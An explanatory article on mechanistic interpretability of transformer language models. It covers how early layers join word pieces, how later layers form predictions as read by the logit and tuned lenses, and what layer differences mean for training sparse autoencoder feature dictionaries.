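# How the first, middle and last layers of transformer language models differ, and what this means for training feature dictionaries

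## What is a layer, and what would it mean for layers to compute consistently?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers that all have the same design. After the last layer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each layer has its own weights, so different layers can learn quite different computations. The first few and last few layers seem to behave differently from the many layers between them.

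This matters to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. One of their main tools is the feature dictionary, a learned set of directions, a few of which add up to any one of the network's internal vectors. A dictionary normally covers a single layer. Whether one could cover several depends on how alike the layers are, and "alike" has at least three meanings here that are easy to confuse.

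### One token through GPT-2 small

OpenAI's GPT-2 small is old and tiny by current standards, which makes it a convenient specimen. It is the smallest of the four models in Radford, Wu and colleagues' *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*: 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and room for 1,024 tokens of text at a time. (The paper lists 117 million parameters; a count of the matrices gives 124 million.)

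GPT-2's tokenizer turns the text "Hello world" into two tokens, numbers 15496 and 995, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. To embed the second token, " world", the model looks up row 995 of the embedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It then adds another vector that represents the token's position in the text. We call the result h₀.

This is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. "Reading" the stream just means multiplying it by a weight matrix, and "writing" to it just means adding a vector.

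A layer, also called a block, has two working parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). With layers counted from 1, so that layer l+1 turns hₗ into hₗ₊₁, the update is

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + attention + MLP

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, each using vectors of 64 numbers. At " world", a head computes a query from the current vector and takes its dot product with a key from each position so far, "Hello" and " world". It divides the dot products by 8 (the square root of 64) and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors from the two positions, maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream.

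The MLP works on each position separately. It has 3,072 neurons, four for every dimension of the stream. Each neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the vector, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its output weights, scaled by the result, to the stream.

Before each of these parts, the model normalises the vector by subtracting the mean of its 768 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. The normalised copy goes into attention or the MLP, leaving the stream itself unchanged.

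In GPT-2, the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, as in the two-step version of the update in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). Some other models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so both read hₗ. These include Pythia, a family of open models built for research (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). Pythia is a useful comparison because its 160-million-parameter model has the same 12 layers and width of 768 as GPT-2 small.

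After layer 12, the model normalises the last vector once more, and the unembedding matrix turns it into 50,257 scores, called logits, one per token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Because everything in the stream was added to it, each score is also a sum once the scale of the last normalisation is fixed. Ferrando and colleagues' decomposition splits each score in GPT-2 small into 157 terms: 144 from attention heads, 12 from MLPs, and one from the embedding, which the stream carries directly to the end. So a neuron in layer 2 can directly affect a next-token score, and the architecture doesn't restrict prediction to the last layers.

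### Why the two ends are special

The input to layer 1 consists only of embeddings, while the input to every later layer also includes the output of earlier layers. In Pythia, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP depends only on the current token. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, mainly because their models fail so badly without it.

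The last layer, layer 12, is constrained by how its output is used. Later layers can use what layer 6 writes, combine it with other things, or cancel it. Only the unembedding uses what layer 12 writes, so layer 12 is the last layer that can remove anything in the vector that would distort the scores.

A model with no layers between the embedding and the unembedding shows how much those layers have to supply. Elhage and colleagues consider such a zero-layer model. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it can learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". This already gives a reason to expect that the unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding, because the embedding encodes the current token while the unembedding scores candidates for the next one.

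GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, whereas Pythia has two separate ones. A zero-layer GPT-2 would score a pair of tokens by the dot product of their rows, which is the same in either order. Position and normalisation aside, "Barack" after "Obama" would score as high as "Obama" after "Barack", so the layers have to supply even the distinction between the two orders. The row for " world" also means roughly "the current token is *world*" at h₀ and "the next token should be *world*" at h₁₂. GPT-2 therefore cannot keep one meaning per direction across its full depth. Whether it does so over some shorter stretch of layers is still an open question.

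In the middle layers, some properties of the architecture favour a stable code and others work against it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream until some layer deletes it, so layer 9 can still read a direction written at layer 3, which favours a stable code. But they also saw hints of deletion. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and these may clear what they have just read. Space in the stream is also limited. Halfway up GPT-2 small, 18,432 neurons have written to a stream of 768 dimensions, and another 18,432 in the later layers will read from it. The training loss depends only on the final prediction, so it favours a direction having the same meaning in layers 5 and 6 only so far as this helps the prediction.

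### Three senses of "consistent"

Someone who calls the middle layers consistent might mean that they have a *shared format*, in which the same direction in the residual stream means the same thing at different layers. They might also mean that the layers perform the *same operation*, applying the same function to their different inputs. Or they could mean *tolerance*, where the model's output changes little when somebody removes or moves a layer. All three would hold if the layers were identical and each barely changed the residual stream, which is perhaps why people confuse the claims. But each can hold without the others, as toy models without normalisation can show.

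Suppose a model's layers share only a format, in which one coordinate of the stream means "the word is *Paris*", another "the country is France", and another "the next word is *French*". Layer 5 reads the Paris coordinate and writes to the France coordinate. Layer 6 reads the France coordinate and writes to the *French* coordinate. Every coordinate keeps its meaning from layer to layer, but the two layers do different things, and the model has no tolerance for reordering them. If layer 6 runs first, the France coordinate is still zero, so layer 6 writes nothing and the model never predicts *French*.

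Layers can all perform the same operation even if directions change their meaning from one layer to the next. Suppose every layer rotates the residual stream by 90 degrees in the same plane, which it can do by adding the difference between the rotated vector and the old one. All layers then compute an identical function, but a fact that lay along the horizontal axis before layer 5 lies along the vertical axis after it. If a layer is removed, the final vector is 90 degrees away from the direction the unembedding is set up to use. Swapping two of these layers does no harm because they are identical, so a model can tolerate reordering and still fail when a layer is removed.

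A model can tolerate having two layers swapped or either one deleted even when the layers have different functions and a coordinate changes meaning between them. Suppose layer 7 stores "inside a quotation" in some coordinate, layer 8 overwrites it with "this sentence is long", and no later layer gives that coordinate much weight. Deleting either layer, or swapping the two, would barely change the model's output.

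*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) suggests that middle layers share a representation space but perform different operations on it, which would make them consistent in one sense but not in another. Part of the evidence is that running the middle layers in reverse or random order degraded the model gracefully, and did less damage than skipping them. Graceful degradation alone would also fit the quotation example, where nothing reads what the layers write. The comparison with skipping is more informative, because it shows that layers still contributed something useful when their input came from the wrong neighbour. That is hard to explain unless they could read that input. This is decent evidence that the layers share some common format, but it doesn't establish how much of the stream is in that format.

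### A hypothesis about stages

The best-known proposal for what happens at which depth comes from Lad and colleagues. They removed single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and added measurements of attention, neurons and intermediate predictions. A later version of the work covers sixteen models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. From the results they conjecture that inference runs through four stages, in this order:

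| Stage | What the layers would do | What should then be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words, names and phrases | Severe damage when a layer is missing or out of place; attention mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning and context | Simple classifiers find more and more in the vectors, while the intermediate prediction barely improves |
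| Prediction ensembling | Convert those features into candidates for the next token | MLPs matter more; "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of specific tokens, appear |
| Residual sharpening | Clear away leftovers and settle the probabilities | "Suppression neurons", which lower the scores of specific tokens, outnumber prediction neurons |

The intermediate prediction in the table comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a vector from partway through the model.

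Lad and colleagues call the stages universal, but with appropriate caveats. The boundaries between stages are approximate, and more than one stage can occur in a single layer. The curves are averages over many tokens, and the model may process an individual token differently, as when it recalls a fact. Lad and colleagues also do not isolate what makes one model differ from another.

The measurements that suggested the stages are largely the same ones used to identify them, so they are not independent evidence for the stages. Tests with other methods are stronger evidence. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) tests the first stage, detokenization, with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to find out which component makes the difference. In Llama2-7B, the paper traces the joining of English word pieces to layer 1 in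 the paper's numbering, where attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces and the MLP combines it with the last piece. This result fits detokenization well, but it covers only one model and one language and doesn't test the other stages.

If the hypothesis is right, it is hard to treat "the middle layers" as one group. Lad and colleagues put the shift from building features to making predictions at about half depth, which is around layer 6 in a 12-layer model. We would then expect the operation to change partway through the middle layers, whether or not the format does.

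### Feature dictionaries and how to score them

Feature dictionaries learn directions because the vector's 768 separate numbers have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. So there is no reason for coordinate 412 to mean anything. Neurons inside an MLP are better candidates for meaningful units, but *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others.

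A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector z of width d and passes it through a layer of m units, where m is much larger than d:

- encoder: f = ReLU(z·W_enc + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero
- decoder: ẑ = f·W_dec + b_dec
- training loss: ‖z − ẑ‖² + α·(sum of the entries of f)

Each of the m entries is a latent, and its row in W_dec is its direction. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, weighted by α, which pushes most latents to zero. The loss does not measure whether a latent corresponds to anything the model itself uses.

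A small example of the whole setup has d = 2 and m = 3. The latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), the encoder uses the same directions to read, and the decoder has no bias. The three activations in the data are (4, 1), (−1, 3) and (−3, −4).

With no encoder bias, (4, 1) activates the first two latents at strengths 4 and 1, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. The vector (−1, 3) activates only the second latent, at 3, so the SAE reconstructs it as (0, 3), with a squared error of 1. The last vector activates only the third latent, at 5, and the SAE reconstructs it exactly. If the encoder bias is −1 for every latent, the weak activation for the first vector disappears, but every other activation also shrinks by 1, so the SAE reconstructs (4, 1) as (3, 0).

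L0 is the number of active latents per vector. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error divided by the variance of the data. The three vectors average to (0, 0) and their squared lengths sum to 52, so here the FVU is the total squared error divided by 52.

| Encoder | Average L0 | Total squared error | FVU | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias 0 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.019 | 13 |
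| Bias −1 | 1 | 5 | 0.096 | 9 |
| Keep only the largest | 1 | 2 | 0.038 | 12 |

The training loss over the three vectors is 1 + 13α with no bias and 5 + 9α with a bias of −1, so the sparser setting has the lower loss when α is greater than 1. The last row is a TopK SAE with K = 1, which keeps the K largest activations, sets the rest to zero and has no sparsity penalty. It is as sparse as the biased version but has well under half the error, because it does not shrink the activations it keeps. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret without its L0.

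Neither number measures whether the lost part mattered to the model. To test this, researchers replace z with ẑ, run the rest of the model, and record the loss increase, which is how much worse the model now predicts text. Take the TopK reconstruction of (4, 1), which is (4, 0). Suppose the rest of the model only chooses between two next tokens, and the correct token's score minus the other's equals the second coordinate. The correct token's probability then falls from 0.73 to 0.50, and the prediction loss rises by 0.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the score difference equals the first coordinate instead, the loss doesn't change, even though the reconstruction and its FVU are the same in both cases. Because the loss increase depends on how the rest of the model uses z, it is hard to compare across depths. An error at layer 3 passes through nine more layers that may amplify or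 absorb it, while an error after layer 12 directly affects the scores.

An SAE for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents (32 per dimension) has about 38 million weights. Twelve of them, one for each layer, have about 453 million, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small itself. Sharing one dictionary across layers would save most of those weights, but in the toy models this works only when features keep the same directions from layer to layer. In the Paris example, a single dictionary would serve before and after both layers, although the layers do different jobs and can't be reordered. In the rotating model, every layer computes the same function, but the directions fitted at one layer would be wrong at the next.

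## What do the first layers do?

A full model still contains the zero-layer model as the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, ignoring position, this path is equivalent to a table with a score for every pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion in total. It can capture little more than which token tends to follow which, and only roughly, because all the scores are computed from 768-dimensional vectors.

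In a full model, the layers can learn the regular part of these statistics, such as nouns following adjectives. The direct path is then most useful for pairs that no general rule predicts, like "Barack" and "Obama". GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a token's score for following itself is the dot product of its row with itself. This is larger than its dot product with any other row of the same length. Ignoring normalisation, the direct path therefore tends to predict "Barack" after "Barack", and the layers have to correct this.

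### Is the first layer part of the embedding?

Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding and write that it is "only" a function of the current token. This can't be true of the whole layer, because its attention reads earlier positions, as it does in any other layer. The only exception is the very first token, which has nothing earlier to read. But the statement is exactly right for one part of the layer in some models.

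With Pythia's parallel layers and an embedding e, the stream after the first layer is

h₁ = [e + MLP(e)] + attention

Pythia handles position inside attention, so e depends only on the token. One could compute the part in brackets once for every token in the vocabulary and store the results as a second embedding matrix. The first MLP would then be redundant, although attention would still need the original e. In this fairly strong sense, the MLP extends the embedding. For the same reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) leaves Pythia's first layer out of its search for neurons that respond to particular phrases.

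Llama, Meta's family of open models, runs attention before the MLP, as GPT-2 does, so the first MLP's output in both can depend on every token so far. The statement could still be roughly true of these models if the first layer's attention wrote little that affected the MLP's output.

In GPT-2, the first attention layer seems to write quite a lot. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked this out from the weights, without running the model. Since h₀ is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector, an attention score between two positions can be expanded into separate terms, one of which depends only on the two tokens. This term shows which earlier tokens a head favours regardless of position. For the piece "iens", heads 4 and 7 favour " sap", as in "sapiens", above every other token in the vocabulary. For "tarian",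 head 4 favours "Liber". Head 7 also links names, and its top candidates for " Jackson" include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

Kamoda and colleagues then scored each of the 12 heads by how well this term picks out tokens that form a pair with the current one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, but the lowest score was 0.29, so only some heads do this. The terms that depend on position alone favour nearby tokens. The weights don't show how much the later layers rely on the result. Still, GPT-2's first layer is clearly set up to find other pieces of the same word, which it could not do using the current token alone.

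### Joining the pieces of a word

Tokenizers split words by frequency rather than by meaning. "Unhappiness", for example, might become "un", "h" and "appiness". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the whole word first becomes available at its last token. The model has to move information from the earlier tokens to that position and combine it into a representation of the word.

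Attention brings information from a word's first piece to its second. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, on 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia text. The second piece attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and then its attention to that piece fell by up to 90%. Single-token words also attended to the token before them in the early layers, but much less. In later layers, they attended to the preceding token more than second pieces did.

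Lad and colleagues looked for individual heads that do this, known as subjoiner heads. They compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens form a word, such as "shenanigans" or "circumnavigate", with inputs that don't end in such a word. Their clearest example is layer 2, head 5 of Pythia 2.8B (probably the third layer, as their software counts from 0). This head attends most to the word's first token and progressively less to the later ones when it processes the word's last token. A head that attended most to nearby tokens would show the opposite pattern.

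A large attention weight shows where a head reads, but not whether this has any effect. Testing for an effect requires an intervention, such as the activation patching that Busigin and Pinter did in Llama2-7B. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, split them artificially, and compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word, both near the end of the model. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

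These failures affect what the model predicts. After "advance" + "d", its predictions include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet". After "ad" + "vanced", it predicts much the same continuations as after the unsplit word "advanced".

"Poor" and "error" have the same last piece, so any difference between the two runs at that position must come from the earlier piece. Busigin and Pinter copied one component's output at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far this moved the final vector towards the successful word. Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Three heads accounted for most of this. The effect is fairly specific to word pieces. With a measure adapted to both cases, the same intervention closed 51% of the gap for split words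 but only 6% for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

Copying anything from the first layer had no effect in these pairs. The model learned this, since Llama's architecture allows the first layer's attention to read the earlier piece. Yet deleting the first MLP's output did about as much damage as deleting the second's. Together, these results suggest that Llama2-7B's first MLP mainly works on the current token. If so, Lad's statement is closer to true in this model than the architecture guarantees, at least for joining words.

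To isolate the MLP's role, Busigin and Pinter used 6,254 pairs of words with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both start with "fo". Attention then writes nearly the same thing in both runs, and copying its output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the second layer's MLP output closed 53%. So the MLP combines the current piece with the signal that attention brings from the earlier one.

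Gurnee and colleagues studied how an MLP with only a few thousand neurons can cover all the words and phrases in a language, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words. They searched for neurons that respond to a compound but not to pairs containing just one of its words, and found many that separated the two almost perfectly.

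On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The model can still tell phrases apart by combining neurons. For example, three neurons from one layer all respond to "social security", but their other triggers differ, so the sum of their activations is high almost only for "social security". This kind of superposition suits two-token phrases particularly well because only one can end at any given token, so the neurons never have to represent two at once.

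Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the MLPs look words up or assemble them from their tokens. Kaplan and colleagues favour lookup in an internal lexicon. They read each MLP output by finding the nearest token in the *input* embedding matrix, and saw the full word appear in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream. For words split into several tokens, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", they deleted the MLP outputs that matched the full word, in about 5% of layers. This reduced the share of words they could read from the stream from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

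That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment used the same readout to choose which outputs to delete and to measure the damage. A second test avoids this problem by asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names had been split in two. Accuracy was 88% with no deletions, 74% with random deletions and 41% with targeted ones. This is good evidence that the targeted outputs matter for understanding the word, though it doesn't show how the MLP produced them.

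Busigin and Pinter argue against lookup because the word's representation improves smoothly, with no threshold, as they scale the second layer's MLP output up from zero. This doesn't seem to count against lookup, since a vector retrieved from a table would also have a gradual effect if added gradually. Scaling the MLP's input would be a better test.

### One vector for the whole word

Once a word's tokens have been joined, the last token's vector seems to represent the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues first tested this with 10,000 real words of two to four tokens and as many nonwords, made by shuffling the words' tokens while keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They used a simple nearest-neighbour classifier to tell words from nonwords by the last token's vector. In Llama2-7B, its accuracy was little better than chance in the first few layers, rose steeply between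 layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. With the second-to-last token's vector, it reached only 61%, so recognising common runs of tokens can't account for most of the result.

The researchers also checked which word the vector represents. When they artificially split a word, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", the input embedding nearest to the last piece's vector at layer 15 was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. For words that are always several tokens, no such embedding exists, so the researchers inserted the vector into a new prompt in place of a token and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced all the pieces in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of words, no layer's vector worked, so the internal vocabulary either has gaps or has entries that this method can't detect.

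As a representation of the whole word forms, its individual tokens become harder to recover. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to recover the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. At most positions, the classifiers could still do this many layers into the model. At the last token of a name like "Star Wars", their accuracy on both the current and previous tokens dropped sharply within the early layers. The same happened at the last token of ordinary multi-token words, of which the Llama-2-7b test included about 80,000. The first and middle tokens of names did not show this sharp drop.

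"Erasure" is perhaps too strong a word. When a linear classifier fails to detect a token, this shows only that the information is no longer encoded in the way the classifier was trained to detect. The model must still be able to recover the tokens somehow, since in the repetition test it wrote them all out from a single vector. It seems more likely that the early layers replace a record of the tokens with a representation of the word, from which later layers can still work out the spelling.

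The effect is also too noisy to identify individual words. Feucht and colleagues scored sequences of tokens by how much information about them disappeared between layers 1 and 9 (counting from 0), and used the scores to extract a vocabulary from 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 extracted sequences were multi-token words or named entities, but these were less than 2% of the multi-token words and named entities in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the extracted sequences were multi-token words or named entities. Llama-3-8b has a larger token vocabulary, so fewer words are split into several tokens, and many of its sequences were longer expressions or pieces of code.

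In the early layers, the vector at "appiness" stops representing a fragment and starts representing "unhappiness", so a dictionary trained before this change should need more token-like latents than one trained after it. The early layers can still share a format despite this change, because a direction for "cats" can mean the same thing in all of them even if it only becomes active at "ts" after a few layers.

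Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as moving from the embedding's basis to that of the residual stream. The experiments on Llama2-7B suggest that this is partly right. The change of basis does not seem complete, since the input embeddings can be used to read layer 15 and the model can take a vector from layer 5 as input. But there is probably some change, because Kaplan and colleagues applied a learned rotation and then a short round of training when they turned such vectors into permanent vocabulary entries.

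Busigin and Pinter report the same division of labour between attention and the MLP in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers needed to join a word's pieces varies. It is 1 to 5 in models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside attention, such as Llama and Pythia, and 5 to 10 in models that add a learned position vector, such as GPT-2. Busigin and Pinter attribute the difference to the position encoding rather than to model size. This may be right, but models with learned position vectors also tend to be older and to have had less training, and a comparison of twelve finished models can't easily separate these causes. The extra layers don't mean that the joining starts later, since GPT-2's attention already favours matching pieces in its first layer.

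### Does local context come first?

If early layers mainly join words and phrases, their attention should stay close to the current token. To check this, Lad and colleagues measured how much attention went to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, averaged over all heads in each layer. Early layers concentrated on nearby tokens, and this gradually weakened with depth.

Many attention heads attend heavily to the first token of the text, whatever it is, a pattern linked to very large activations at that position. If deeper layers give that token more attention, the share for nearby tokens shrinks even when those layers don't gather more information from further away.

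A study of Qwen3-0.6B, a small 28-layer model from Alibaba, seems to contradict the idea that early layers gather context. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined cases where the model chose a wrong token. They traced the difference between that token's score and the correct token's score back through the layers. At the position of the prediction, they separated contributions from that position itself, from the first token of the text, and from all other tokens.

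Leaving out the first token, the position itself supplied about 73% of the total in the early layers (the embedding and layers 0 to 8), and other tokens supplied about 27%. The share from other tokens rose to 51% in layers 9 to 18 and was still about 49% in the last nine layers. These figures support a rise after the early layers, but hardly the mid-model peak of context integration that Tan and colleagues describe. The first token's contribution also grew with depth, from about 15% of the other two combined to between 27% and 36%, which fits the worry about reading too much into the attention distances.

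Early layers that join neighbouring tokens and middle layers that gather more distant context would produce both sets of results. However, Tan and colleagues didn't sort the contributions by distance, so their study can't confirm this explanation. Several features of the method would also make word-joining hard to see:

- They measured only the position that makes the prediction. Most joining happens at the ends of words elsewhere in the prompt. When later attention carries the finished word to the prediction, it counts as a contribution from another token in a later layer.
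- They traced the difference between two candidate tokens. Joining a word may be essential to both scores and still cancel out of the difference.
- The position's own share is whatever remains after subtracting the other two. It includes information that the stream carries forward from the layer before, and probably many small contributions that they pruned from the graph.
- The early group spans nine layers and the embedding. If Qwen3-0.6B joins words within five layers, like the other models with rotary positions, nearly half of the group comes after the joining.

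The sample is also small and unusual, consisting of 23 errors that Tan and colleagues could not explain from the input tokens alone. The Qwen result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that early layers join word pieces, but it does count against the broader idea that they gather most of the context. A better comparison would repeat the attribution at the last pieces of words, layer by layer, and separate neighbouring tokens from distant ones.

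## What do the last layers do?

Once the early layers have joined tokens into words, the vector at a position represents something in the text so far. By the end of the last layer, it has to represent what comes next, because the unembedding uses it to compute scores for the next token. Researchers mostly track this change with the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post called *interpreting gpt*.

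### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens treats a vector from partway through the model as if it were the last one. With Norm for the final normalisation and W_U for the unembedding matrix, it differs from the real computation only in leaving out what the later layers add:

- real scores = Norm(hₗ + later updates)·W_U
- LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm(hₗ)·W_U

A toy model has two layers, a stream of four numbers, and a vocabulary of "Barack", "Obama" and "the". It normalises a vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, as Llama does. The unembedding uses the first three normalised numbers as the scores of the three tokens and ignores the fourth. When the current token is "Barack", layer 1 adds (−1, 2, 2, 0) to the stream and layer 2 adds (−1, 2, −2, 0).

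| | Vector | After normalisation | "Barack" | "Obama" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| h₁ | (1, 2, 2, 0) | (0.67, 1.33, 1.33, 0) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| h₂ | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

The lens first returns the current token, then two equally likely candidates, and then "Obama". In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the intermediate predictions approach the final one fairly steadily.

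Lad and colleagues applied the lens to their own set of models. The predictions stay spread over many tokens through the early and middle layers. From around the midpoint they concentrate on fewer tokens, and their KL divergence from the final prediction (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) falls steadily. One sentence in the paper calls this divergence low in the early and middle layers, which looks like a mistake, because if the early predictions were already close to the final one, the divergence could fall only slightly in later layers.

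### Why the lens misreads earlier layers

The logit lens is less reliable than the toy model suggests. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tried it on a sample passage with GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open 32-layer model, and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction is often just the current token in more than half the layers.

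Part of the trouble is that the lens replaces the later updates with zero, but their average may not be zero. Suppose layer 2 of the toy model subtracts 2 from the third coordinate for every input, and its other changes average out to zero. Then we learn nothing about this particular text from the 40% for "the" at h₁, because the model always removes it. Adding the constant (0, 0, −2, 0) before applying the lens raises "Obama" from 40% to 63%.

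To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over many texts and compared the result with the same average for the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differ by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. For comparison, the average final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits.

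The lens also assumes that every layer uses the last layer's format, but according to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, the stream's contents may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. A few dimensions have very high variance in some layers but not in others. Normalisation divides by the overall size of the vector, so these dimensions can shrink all the others. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. Even without them, the correlations between dimensions change gradually with depth, and often sharply at the last layer.

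The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned map for each layer:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The vector bₗ stands in for the constant part of the missing updates, and the matrix Aₗ can rotate or stretch hₗ into the last layer's format. Training adjusts only Aₗ and bₗ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. For GPT-2 small, Aₗ has about 590,000 entries, whereas a new unembedding would need 38.6 million for each layer.

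Belrose and colleagues found much less bias with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, and much lower perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss) across the models they tried. The tuned lens also did better in an indirect test on Pythia 12B, based on the idea that questions that are hard to learn should also need more layers. For each benchmark question, they counted the layers it took for the model's answer to stop changing and the training steps it took for the final layer's answer to settle. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation between the two counts was positive on all eleven benchmarks, from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was lower on eight of them and negative on two.

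A trained map such as the tuned lens might pick up information that the model doesn't use. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested this by finding the directions that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, and erasing them from the model one at a time. Directions that affected the lens's output more also tended to affect the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses, but weaker evidence that the model has already formed a prediction at that depth, since a linear map could learn to predict "Obama" from the embedding of "Barack" before any layer has run.

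In the four-stage hypothesis, the first half of the model makes little progress towards a prediction. But Lad and colleagues measured progress with the uncorrected lens, so a mismatch in format may have hidden some of it. With the tuned lens, predictions tend to improve smoothly with each layer. Belrose and colleagues also found that, at least 95% of the time, each layer of Pythia 6.9B moves the stream slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Progress therefore seems to start well before the midpoint, and the layers after it may partly be converting the prediction into the format that the unembedding can read.

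### Neurons that raise or lower the scores of particular tokens

The logit lens also works on a single neuron. Multiplying an MLP neuron's output weights, w_out, by W_U gives a list of how strongly the neuron directly pushes each token's score up or down. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) classified neurons by the kurtosis and skew of this list. Kurtosis is high when the effects on a few tokens are much larger than the rest. Skew is positive if those large effects are mostly increases and negative if they are mostly decreases.

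Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and a neuron adds 1 to the scores of ten of them, all years, without changing the rest. This is a prediction neuron, and its effects on the scores have a kurtosis of 98 and a skew of 9.8, compared with 3 and 0 for a bell curve. A suppression neuron that subtracts 1 from the same ten scores has the same kurtosis but a skew of −9.8. A neuron that raises half the scores and lowers the other half has a kurtosis of only 1 and a skew of 0. Gurnee and colleagues found real neurons like this, including one that raises the scores of tokens starting with a space. They called them partition neurons, which can be recognised by their high variance.

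In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway up, until suppression neurons abruptly became more common than them at the end. Lad and colleagues found a similar pattern in sixteen models. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, peak at roughly 85% of depth (about layer 20 in a 24-layer model) and become rarer in the last 10%, where suppression neurons outnumber them. The density of both types varies a lot between model families. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

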